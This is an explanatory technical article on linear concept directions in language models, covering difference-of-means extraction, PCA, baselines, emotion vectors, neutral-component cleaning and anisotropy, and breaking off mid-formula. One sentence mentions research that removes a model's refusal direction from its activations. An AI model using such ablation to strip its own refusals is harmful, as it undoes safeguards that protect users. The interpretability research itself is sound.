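# Linear concept directions in language models: how layer, examples, hook placement and model size affect them

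## What a concept direction is and where in the model it is found

A concept direction is a direction in which a language model's internal numbers, called activations, shift when a concept is present in the text. Researchers have looked for directions for positive and negative sentiment, truth and falsehood, French versus English, and emotions such as fear and calm. A direction for an emotion is called an emotion vector. Researchers can use a concept direction to measure how strongly a passage involves the concept, or to push the model's output toward or away from it.

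### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes step by step how they process text. Given the unfinished sentence "She read the letter and began to", a tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary ("cat" might become 1777). A lookup table then converts each token number into a long list of numbers called an embedding. At this stage, "letter" has the same embedding whether the letter comes from a bank or a lover.

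The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small network), which works on each token's numbers separately. Neither part overwrites what is already there. Both add their output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. For one token, after layer L:

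h(L) = h(0) + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

Here h(0) is the embedding. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the same sum and points out that the model's parts have no other way to pass information between layers or between tokens. What an early layer adds therefore stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

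Attention gives each token information only from the tokens before it, so the numbers at "letter" can depend on "She read the" but not on "began". Only the last token can draw on the whole input, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on all of it. After the final layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the last token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The program picks a token, perhaps "cry", adds it to the text and runs the model again.

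An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one point in this process. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers* has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. If our seven words make seven tokens, and we count only the residual stream after each layer, that model produces 224 activations, or more than 900,000 numbers. A concept direction for the same model is also a list of 4,096 numbers, so we can compare it with any of the 224 activations.

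### Projection and cosine similarity

A vector is a list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow. Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, so let the activation be h = (4, 3), which has length √(16 + 9) = 5, and let the concept direction be u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

The projection of the activation h = (4, 3) on the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. It measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the lengths of both vectors, 4.8 / (5 × 1) = 0.96, so it measures only how closely their directions match, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same). Doubling h to (8, 6) doubles the projection to 9.6 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. For the activation (−4, 3), both are zero. Adding 2u to the original h gives (5.2, 4.6) and raises the projection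 by 2, to 6.8.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine that would seem small in two dimensions can be far larger than chance would produce. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to find a sentiment direction in the first layer of the small model GPT-2. The cosines between the five resulting directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of them.

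Both measures, though, depend on the convention of multiplying vectors with the ordinary dot product, which training does not single out as the right choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that the space of final activations can be stretched, and the word vectors compressed to match, in a way that changes the cosines between concepts but leaves every prediction the same. The paper proposes a different product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and the sex of the person in it, are at right angles.

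### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea behind all this work is the linear representation hypothesis: language models represent many concepts that people recognise as directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives it as a formula. At a fixed layer,

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where b is a constant, each v is a direction of length 1, the directions are nearly at right angles, and each α gives the amount of one ingredient in this activation. To read the amount for one direction v, compute α̂ = (h − b) · v, a projection. To change it to a chosen value α′, replace h with h + (α′ − α̂)v.

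The formula combines three claims that need separate evidence: that projection detects the concept, that adding the vector changes it, and that the length along the direction is the concept's strength.

To test how well their directions read sentiment, Tigges and colleagues projected tokens from ordinary web text onto them and took the tokens with the most extreme values at either end. GPT-4's judgments matched the sign of the projection for 78 to 89 percent of these tokens, depending on the method used to find the direction. A simple classifier or projection used in this way is called a probe.

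Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other, multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added the result to the activations for a new prompt, "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". One example is weak evidence, but they also measured the effect over many completions. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

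Strength is the hardest of the three to test, because the experimenter needs texts that differ in degree and in little else. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user had just taken some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. They varied only the number, from safe to dangerous, and the projections on the emotion vectors changed with the dose. In a steering experiment, Tigges and colleagues added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction to a very positive film review, and the continuations grew steadily more negative while staying mostly coherent.

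### One claim without the others

Reading a concept and steering with it can call for different vectors. Suppose anger moves activations along (1, 0) and capital letters move them along (1, 1). Projecting onto (1, 0) doesn't separate the two, because capitals also raise the first number. Projecting onto (1, −1) measures anger without interference from capitals, because capitals raise both numbers equally and the subtraction cancels them. But adding (1, −1) to the activations changes capitals as well as anger, because it equals two steps of anger minus one step of capitals. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a vector for adding and a vector for reading are different mathematical objects. A computer stores both as the same kind of list, but they follow different rules when the coordinates change.

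The gap between reading and steering also appears in real models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 models, using true and false statements about which country a city is in. They found one direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and another by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier. On new statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the two directions separated true from false about equally well. They then added each direction to the activations for false statements and measured how much the model's labelling changed, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction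 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.58 and 0.55, so the size of the gap between reading and steering also depends on the model.

Marks and Tegmark also found that a direction can change a model's verdicts even when it detects truth poorly. They took a direction from text with no factual content, where the last token was either likely or unlikely. As a truth detector, it did worse than chance on some sets of statements. Yet adding it moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts by 0.70, more than any of their logistic-regression directions did. The direction may have worked by acting on probability rather than truth, since the two are almost perfectly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish-word statements used for the test.

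A token's position along a concept direction may not track the concept's strength, even when the direction separates the concept's extremes. When Tigges and colleagues sorted tokens by their projection on the sentiment direction, the two ends were clearly positive and clearly negative, but neutral words filled a wide middle instead of changing gradually from one to the other. A word slightly further along the direction in that region is therefore not necessarily more positive. Braun cites experiments on recurrent networks, an older design, in which different lengths along the same axis represented different things.

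Some uses of a direction don't depend on the length of its vector. Yao and colleagues cite work on the direction for refusing harmful requests, in which researchers added a vector to the model's activations in one experiment and removed the activations' component along that vector in another. The vector's length affects the addition but not the removal.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features of a text correspond to directions, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version is false because some features need more than one dimension. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be treated as a feature it doesn't cover. The survey also notes that the best-known proofs,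 including those of Park and colleagues, apply only to the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. The case for directions in the middle layers therefore rests on experiments and has to be made separately for each concept.

### Neurons, word embeddings and sparse-autoencoder features

A concept direction is a weighted mixture of all the numbers in an activation, whereas a neuron is one unit in an MLP and outputs a single number. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the stream's individual entries have no special role. Consistent with this, the sentiment directions of Tigges and colleagues spread over many entries. Mixtures can also represent far more features than single entries can. Only 4,096 directions can be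 exactly at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, but vastly more can be nearly so. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a model could store and still read out linearly grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

A token's word embedding is the same in every context, but the activations a concept direction is applied to change with the sentence. In "You never fail", the activation for "fail" starts on the negative side of GPT-2's sentiment direction and moves to the positive side after a few layers. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 such negations and, using one of their directions, detected the flip in 96 percent of them.

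Concept directions and sparse-autoencoder features are found in different ways. To find a concept direction, researchers choose a concept and gather examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without concept labels, to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect the dictionary and name what they find, as Anthropic did with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. A concept direction may coincide with one dictionary entry, or the concept may correspond to several.

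### History

The idea is older than transformers. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is close to "Queen", and that the same arithmetic correctly answered almost 40 percent of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms. But in later tests described by Lee and colleagues, one well-known set of word vectors scored 75 percent on one collection of analogies and under 30 percent on a larger one. Work on directions inside language models expanded in 2023 with the steering vectors of Turner and colleagues, the sentiment and truth directions, and *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which applied such methods to honesty and power-seeking. Park and colleagues developed the theory for concepts with a natural opposite, and *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical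 Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended it to concepts without one, such as "animal". Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published vectors for 171 emotions in Claude.

### The four choices in every extraction

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation has no definite meaning unless it specifies the model, the place in it, the feature and the data. Someone extracting a direction has to choose each of these.

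A concept direction depends on the examples, the layer, the recording point and the model. The examples define the concept in practice, so stories about frightened people and first-person complaints of fear may yield different directions for "afraid". The layer matters because the residual stream at layer 5 of 32 is a different sum from the one at layer 20. Within a layer, the researcher must choose which token to record and where in the computation to record it, such as before or after the attention part. A hook, a piece of code attached to a named point in the model, records the numbers there. A direction from one model does not simply carry over to another, and often it cannot even be added because the models use different numbers of values per token. GPT-2-XL uses 1,600, and the model in *Language-Switching Triggers* uses 4,096.

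## How a direction is computed from examples

To find a direction for fear, a researcher averages a model's activations over many texts about frightened people, then subtracts the average over a set of comparison texts. This method is called difference of means. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies it to a particle-physics network, describes it as the most common way to build a steering vector in language models.

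### The difference of means

For one model, layer and recording point, the steps are:

1. Collect N₊ texts with the concept and N₋ baseline texts.
2. Run the model on each text and record one activation h per text.
3. Average the activations in each group, which gives m₊ and m₋.
4. Subtract: v = m₊ − m₋ = (1/N₊) Σ h₊ − (1/N₋) Σ h₋.

Researchers often divide v by its length afterwards, because many uses need only the direction.

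The activation for a single text about a frightened person also reflects the text's setting, length and style. Averaging cancels these features as long as they are equally common in both groups. If most of the frightened characters are outdoors and most of the comparison characters are indoors, v is partly a direction for being outdoors.

Examples sometimes come in pairs, such as one question with a desired and an undesired answer. The average of the pair differences then equals the difference of the two averages. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this vector is the best constant shift from the negative activations to the positive ones. They measure the error of a shift v by

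L(v) = average over pairs of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The derivative of L is 2v minus twice the average of (h₊ − h₋). It is zero only when v equals that average, and because L is convex, this point is the minimum. The proof requires only that the activations have finite means. It restates the fact that an average minimises squared error, so it guarantees a good fit in activation space but does not show how the shift will affect what the model writes.

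The method also doesn't account for how much the differences vary between pairs. For example, if two pairs have differences (1, 5) and (1, −5), their average is (1, 0), which resembles neither. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* notes that, for its own steering vectors, the responses of single pairs can be large and still cancel in the mean.

### Principal components and classifiers

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first component. Zou and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between paired activations and used the first component as the concept direction. If the differences are (1, 5) and (1, −5), PCA first subtracts their mean, (1, 0), which leaves (0, 5) and (0, −5). The first component is therefore (0, 1), at right angles to the difference of means, (1, 0).

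PCA on the paired differences fails even in the ideal case, where every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*. The difference of means returns v\* exactly, but Im and Li point out that the first principal component is undefined because the differences have no variance. This failure depends on subtracting the mean before PCA. Without that step, PCA would also recover v\*. Applying PCA to the activations themselves returns whatever varies most across the texts, which may be their topic or length.

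Logistic regression fits a weight vector w so that σ(w · h), a number between 0 and 1, predicts whether h comes from the positive group. Im and Li show that if w starts at zero, the first training step moves it exactly along the difference of means. After that, each example is weighted by its prediction error, so easy examples soon have little effect and hard ones can turn w away from the difference of means.

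That turn away from the difference of means improves classification, which is easier to see with a related method, the Fisher criterion, the basis of linear discriminant analysis. It selects the direction that separates the group averages while keeping the spread within each group small. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), and within each group the two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the Fisher direction, (1, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the difference of means.

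In real models, logistic regression and the difference of means often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them layer by layer. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. Braun found that datasets whose two groups separate well along the difference of means also tend to separate well along the logistic-regression direction. The corresponding correlation with linear discriminant analysis was not statistically significant.

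Im and Li also compared how well the methods steer Llama-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. They took every vector from the residual stream at layer 13 and used a validation set to choose how strongly to apply each one, from 0.5 to 3 times its length. The difference of means performed best on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the average probability of the target answer was 85.7 percent with the difference of means, 79.5 percent with the classifier and 64.3 percent with the first component of the differences.

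The classifier may have done worse partly because its vector was short. On corrigibility, it pointed in much the same direction as the difference-of-means vector but was far shorter, and a multiplier of at most 3 may not have made up for that. When the model instead answered open-ended questions and GPT-4 scored the answers, the difference of means did better on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The classifier did much better on corrigibility, with a gap of 7.58 points between positive and negative steering, compared with 2.28 for the difference of means.

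The theorem concerns moving negative activations to positive ones, but in use the vector shifts every activation, including those that are already positive. On corrigibility questions that the unsteered model already answered as intended, adding the difference of means lowered the probability of that answer by 44 percentage points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it by 11.

Different directions may steer a model about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with first principal components for several traits. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects on the output differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, and the difference was at most 0.27 in every comparison. The paper concludes that the extraction method does not determine a unique steering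 direction. But two vectors that both do very little would also have similar effects, so the conclusion depends on evidence that each vector works by itself.

The difference of means is a sensible default for computing a steering direction. A classifier is the better choice for detecting a concept whose examples overlap with the baseline. Both methods depend on which examples the researcher puts in the baseline.

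### Three baselines

The average activation over a concept's examples is a poor direction on its own, because activations are not centred on zero. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes them as offset in a consistent direction, so the averages for fear and for cookery would both point largely along that offset. Subtracting a baseline removes the offset. If a concept has an opposite, the opposite's examples can provide the baseline. The 2023 paper introduced explicit centring for concepts without an opposite. In GPT-J, this centring improved steering at the best layer, but not at every layer.

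Researchers on emotion vectors choose among opposite examples, neutral text and the average over all the emotions they study. A small example shows how much depends on this. Let the average activations be

- neutral = (0, 0)
- happy = (1, 0.8)
- sad = (1, −0.8)

where the first number means "emotional text" and the second separates pleasant from unpleasant. The three baselines give:

| Baseline | Happy vector | Sad vector | Cosine |
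|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | (1, 0.8) | (1, −0.8) | 0.22 |
| Mean of the two emotions | (0, 0.8) | (0, −0.8) | −1 |
| The opposite emotion | (0, 1.6) | (0, −1.6) | −1 |

Every row uses the same data. With the neutral baseline, the cosine is (1 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 1.64 = 0.22, because both vectors include the shift from neutral to emotional text. Subtracting the mean of the two emotions, (1, 0), removes that shift and makes the vectors exact opposites.

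The cosine is −1 because of the baseline, not because happiness and sadness are opposites. Any two different vectors become exact opposites when their own mean is subtracted from each. For example, sad = (1, −0.8) and gloomy = (1, −0.4) are nearly synonyms, and their mean is (1, −0.6). Subtracting it gives (0, −0.2) and (0, 0.2), which also have a cosine of −1.

A weaker version of this holds for any number of emotions. Subtracting the mean over all of them makes the vectors sum to zero, so every nonzero vector has a negative cosine with at least one other. Some negative cosines are therefore guaranteed, and the useful information is which pairs have them. The cosines also depend on the word list, because including many unpleasant emotions shifts the mean toward them.

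*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used a neutral baseline to extract vectors for 20 emotions from small open models. No pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine. Happy and sad, for example, had a cosine of 0.322 in the instruct version of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. Jeong took this to suggest that the recipe used on Claude does not carry over directly to small models, but warned that anisotropy, the tendency of all activations to point roughly the same way, could be hiding a weak opposition.

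The baseline offers a simpler explanation. *Extracting and Steering* describes the Claude recipe as subtracting neutral text, but Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over emotions, so the two models were compared using different baselines. A rough calculation suggests that subtracting the mean over emotions would make the cosine between happy and sad weakly negative in SmolLM2 too. The average cosine among the 20 SmolLM2 vectors was 0.357, and Jeong had scaled them all to length 1, so the squared length of their mean is about 0.389. If happy and sad are typical of the 20, subtracting the mean changes their cosine from 0.322 to (0.322 − 0.389) / (1 − 0.389) = −0.11.

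*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) uses both baselines. The main analysis subtracts the mean over 21 categories, including neutral. A separate analysis, in which the models write their own stories, subtracts the mean over ten neutral stories. Cosines from the two analyses are not directly comparable.

Some measurements don't depend on the choice of baseline. The difference between the happy and sad vectors is (0, 1.6) with either the neutral or the mean baseline, so the distance between them is the same. PCA over a set of emotion vectors is also unaffected, because it starts by subtracting their mean. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) did not subtract the mean over emotions when building its vectors. Their first principal component correlated with human ratings of valence at up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B,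 compared with 0.81 in Claude. Subtracting the mean could not have changed those correlations, but it would change the cosines between the vectors and the effect of steering with any one of them.

The right baseline for steering depends on the starting point. Adding the neutral-baseline vector (1, 0.8) to neutral text at (0, 0) moves it to the happy point. Adding the mean-baseline vector (0, 0.8) instead moves it to a point that is pleasant but unemotional. Turning sad text happy requires adding happy minus sad, which is (0, 1.6).

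*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of four emotions in a speech model, subtracts neutral speech, scales each emotion vector to length 1 and finds the single axis that accounts for most of the four vectors together. A setting called beta then determines how much of this shared axis each vector keeps. In the happy–sad example, the shared axis is (1, 0) and accounts for 61 percent of the two scaled vectors. Keeping all of it gives a cosine of 0.22 between happy and sad, the same as subtracting neutral speech alone, and keeping none of it gives −1.

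### The recipe used on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues chose the mean across emotions and added a cleaning step. Their method has become the reference for later work on emotion vectors.

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a chef who gets a harsh review or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of topic and emotion, for a total of 205,200, or 1,200 per emotion. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Each story had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the feeling came through.

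The researchers then ran Claude on the stories and recorded the residual stream at every layer. For each story, they averaged each layer's activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

**Averaging and subtracting.** They averaged the results over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions:

v(emotion) = m(emotion) − (1/171) Σ m(all emotions)

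Every emotion uses the same 100 topics, so the chef and the fence contribute equally to both terms and largely cancel. Anything that regularly accompanies one emotion in the stories does not cancel. For example, the sample stories for "nervous" are full of sweating palms and tight throats, and the ban on emotion words encourages this kind of writing. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

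**Removing neutral components.** Claude also wrote dialogues between a person and an AI assistant about code, facts and practical tasks. The prompt forbade any feeling, down to pleasantries like "Great question!" The researchers applied PCA to the activations on these dialogues and kept the smallest number of components, p₁ to p_k, that together explained 50 percent of the variance. They then deleted those components from every emotion vector:

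v(clean) = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − … − (v · p_k)p_k

This step removes axes along which emotionless text varies a lot, because they probably represent something other than emotion. It can change each vector differently, whereas subtracting a neutral average moves every vector by the same amount.

Most of the published results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where later experiments in the same study found a representation of the emotion relevant to the text Claude was about to produce.

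The resulting vectors for joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity, as do other pairs of opposite valence. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the cleaning step smoothed some of the fluctuation from token to token, but that their qualitative findings, including this one, also held with the raw vectors.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the method on Google's Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had not released the code, stories or neutral dialogues, and had not disclosed how many layers Claude has or how the cleaning worked across layers. So Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 stories and 500 neutral dialogues, computed the neutral components separately at each layer, and read the vectors at layer 31 of 46. In a hand-checked sample of 300 stories, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none used the banned word.

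### What removing neutral components changes

Suppose an emotion vector is (9, 1), the direction from negative to positive sentiment is (0, 1), and neutral text varies almost entirely along (1, 0). The emotion vector's cosine with the sentiment direction is 0.11. Removing its component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which raises the cosine to 1. A large irrelevant component can hide a good direction, and how much it helps to remove that component depends on its size.

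Cleaning had a very large effect in two small models. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for eight emotions from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and kept both the raw and cleaned versions. Their examples were 7,417 comments from GoEmotions, a public dataset with emotion labels, plus 12,810 neutral comments for the cleaning. They used the mean of the other seven emotions as the baseline for each emotion. This gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of all eight, but makes the vector 8/7 as long.

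At the selected layers, a single component explained 99.74 percent of the variance on neutral text in the smaller model and 99.12 percent in the larger one. The 50 percent rule therefore deleted only that component, as would any threshold between 30 and 70 percent.

The table compares the two versions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen comment with an emotion scores higher on that emotion's vector than a randomly chosen comment without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The other rows are about positive and negative tweets.

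| Measure | 0.5B raw | 0.5B cleaned | 3B raw | 3B cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion detection, average AUROC over all layers | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of valence and sentiment directions | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Effect of steering with the valence direction | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Accuracy of a sentiment probe (percent) | 88.66 | 87.99 | 90.70 | 90.09 |
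| Accuracy lost on deleting the emotion directions (points) | 9.33 | 8.67 | 9.67 | 7.00 |

Cleaning turned weak detectors into good ones. It also brought the valence direction much closer to a sentiment direction that Khan and colleagues had computed separately from labelled tweets. The valence direction is the average of the four pleasant emotion vectors minus the average of the four unpleasant ones.

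The steering row shows how far the model's preference between the labels "positive" and "negative" moved when the added vector was 5 percent as long as the activation. The raw valence direction moved it less than the most effective of 50 random directions, which scored 0.187 in the smaller model and 0.590 in the larger. The cleaned direction moved it more than all 50 and came close to the sentiment direction, at 0.398 and 1.305. Every added vector had the same relative length, so a raw direction that lies mostly along an irrelevant axis adds little along the sentiment direction.

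Yet the sentiment probe, a logistic regression on a text's projections onto all eight vectors, did slightly worse with cleaned vectors. This is probably because the regression can already cancel the shared component by giving some projections positive weights and others negative ones, so cleaning adds nothing and may remove useful information. The detection test uses only one projection at a time, so it cannot cancel the shared component this way.

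Deleting the raw emotion directions from the activations reduced accuracy more than deleting the cleaned ones. But the deletions changed the activations by different amounts, so Khan and colleagues scaled them to change the activations as much as deleting random directions did. After scaling, the raw and cleaned deletions reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Compared with random deletion, the extra loss was 2.39 points for raw and 2.23 for cleaned directions in the smaller model, and 1.10 and 1.19 in the larger.

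Khan and colleagues chose the layer for each model using only the performance of the cleaned directions, which favours those directions in the comparison. Every row of the table except the first comes from that layer. The AUROC figures are averages over all layers, so this choice cannot explain the improvement in detection.

The same step mattered much less in Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell found that cleaning removed 18 percent of the variance in the emotion vectors. It raised the correlation between their first principal component and human ratings of valence from 0.681 to 0.720, and between their second component and ratings of arousal from 0.619 to 0.668. Cleaning does not reliably help, though. When Hollowell built vectors from the word embeddings alone, before any layer had run, cleaning raised the valence correlation from 0.378 to 0.479 but lowered the arousal correlation from 0.282 to 0.179.

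Other studies include the step without measuring its effect separately. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which simulates legal proceedings, cleaned its emotion vectors using components from 250 neutral stories. On new stories, the correct emotion then ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 by chance. The cleaned vectors therefore distinguish the emotions, but without a score for the raw vectors, we can't tell how much the cleaning contributed.

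Differences in the examples may explain part of the gap between Qwen and the two larger models. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell used 1,200 stories per emotion on identical topics, so subtraction alone cancelled much of what was unrelated to emotion. The GoEmotions comments were used as people wrote them, without balancing topic or length across emotions. If texts vary mostly along one axis, even a small imbalance between two groups gives their difference a large component along that axis. The models also differ in size and family, and no one has yet run both kinds of examples through the same model with and without cleaning.

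## What makes a direction clean, and how the measures can mislead

Researchers call a direction clean when it seems to represent one concept and little else. The word covers four properties, and a direction can have some without the others. For instance, the raw emotion vectors that Khan and colleagues computed for Qwen were poor detectors individually, but a classifier that used all eight recognised positive and negative tweets about 90 percent of the time.

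| Property | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| It tells the concept from other concepts | Average cosine between the concept vectors |
| It works on new kinds of text | AUROC on texts that played no part in computing it |
| It follows the concept, not something that merely accompanies it | Match with human ratings of valence; output words that the vector favours |
| It changes the output when added | Steering |

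Every one of these measures can give a good score to a poor direction, and the average cosine does so most easily.

### Anisotropy and the neutral-sentence baseline

Two activations from the same layer often have a high cosine whatever their texts are about, a property called anisotropy. Suppose every activation is the sum of a fixed offset of length 10 and a part of length 3 that depends on the text, and that the text-dependent parts are at right angles to the offset and to each other. The cosine between any two activations is then 100 / (100 + 9) = 0.92, even though their text-dependent parts have a cosine of 0.

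In *Extracting and Steering*, Jeong measured it by running small instruct models on 20 neutral factual sentences and averaging the cosines between the sentences' activations. The table also includes the average cosine between a model's 20 emotion vectors where the paper gives it.

| Model | Neutral sentences | Emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.808 | 0.357 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.686 | 0.441 |
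| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.845 | – |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.988 | – |

Jeong concludes from the gaps, 0.451 for SmolLM2 and 0.245 for Llama, that both models have emotion-specific structure. But the neutral-sentence figures come from raw activations, while the emotion figures come from activations with a neutral average subtracted. That subtraction removes the offset from any text. In the example above, it would lower the average cosine from 0.92 to about zero even for texts unrelated to emotion, such as recipes.

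For a fairer comparison, we can work out what cosine the emotion vectors would have if emotion made no difference at all. Let s be the typical squared distance between one story's activation and the average over all stories. An average over n stories then has a random error with squared length s/n, and an average over m neutral stories has one with squared length s/m. Every emotion vector contains the same neutral error, so the dot product of two vectors is about s/m, while each has a squared length of about s/n + s/m. Their cosine is therefore about

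(s/m) / (s/n + s/m) = n / (n + m)

Jeong used ten stories per emotion and, according to *Shared Emotion Geometry*, ten neutral stories, which gives 0.5. The observed values, 0.357 and 0.441, are lower, so the emotions probably differ, but the margins are only 0.14 and 0.06. Even these margins hold only if emotional stories vary no more than neutral ones.

Gemma-3's 0.988 means that only about 1 percent of an activation's squared length changes from text to text. Subtraction would remove an offset of any size from difference vectors if the arithmetic were exact, but computers store numbers to limited precision, so subtracting two nearly equal numbers can leave mostly rounding error. In *Shared Emotion Geometry*, which covers twelve small models, the base version of Gemma-3 1B had an anisotropy of 0.997, and its 16-bit calculations no longer gave valid numbers from about layer 12 onward. Jeong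 advises treating cosines as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds 0.95.

Rescaling the cosines afterwards doesn't help. Jeong compares models through dissimilarity matrices, tables of the distances between every pair of emotion vectors in one model, and measures the correlation between two models' tables. A first attempt at a correction subtracted a constant based on anisotropy from each table and divided by the table's spread. Neither operation affects a correlation, so the correction could not change any result. A useful correction has to change the vectors before the cosines are computed, as neutral-component removal does.

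### Opposite emotions in small models

No small model gave opposite emotions a negative cosine. In *Extracting and Steering*, Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence, much as children experience particular emotions before they form abstract ideas of positive and negative feeling. The neutral baseline is a simpler explanation, and the estimate for happy and sad in SmolLM2 supports it.

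The same estimate gives a stronger result for the lowest cosine Jeong found between opposites, 0.182 for loving and hostile in the base version of Mistral 7B. With generated stories, the average cosine among that model's 20 vectors was 0.439, so their mean has a squared length of 0.467. Subtracting the mean from both vectors changes their cosine to about (0.182 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = −0.53. On this estimate, Mistral represents loving and hostile as clear opposites, but measuring the vectors from a neutral baseline hid this.

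*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) tests this more directly by applying the Claude recipe, including its baseline, to six Gemma 2 models. The main axis of variation among the 171 emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.71 and 0.76 in the two smallest models, which have 2 billion parameters, and at 0.72 and 0.77 in the 27-billion-parameter versions. A 2-billion-parameter model can therefore organise emotions by valence about as well as one more than ten times its size.

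### An average that can hardly move

Subtracting the mean over emotions makes opposites visible, but it also ruins the average cosine as a measure of separation. Take k vectors after subtracting their own mean, so that they sum to zero. Scale each to length 1 and call the results u₁ to u_k. Multiplying out the squared length of their sum gives

‖u₁ + … + u_k‖² = k + k(k − 1)c

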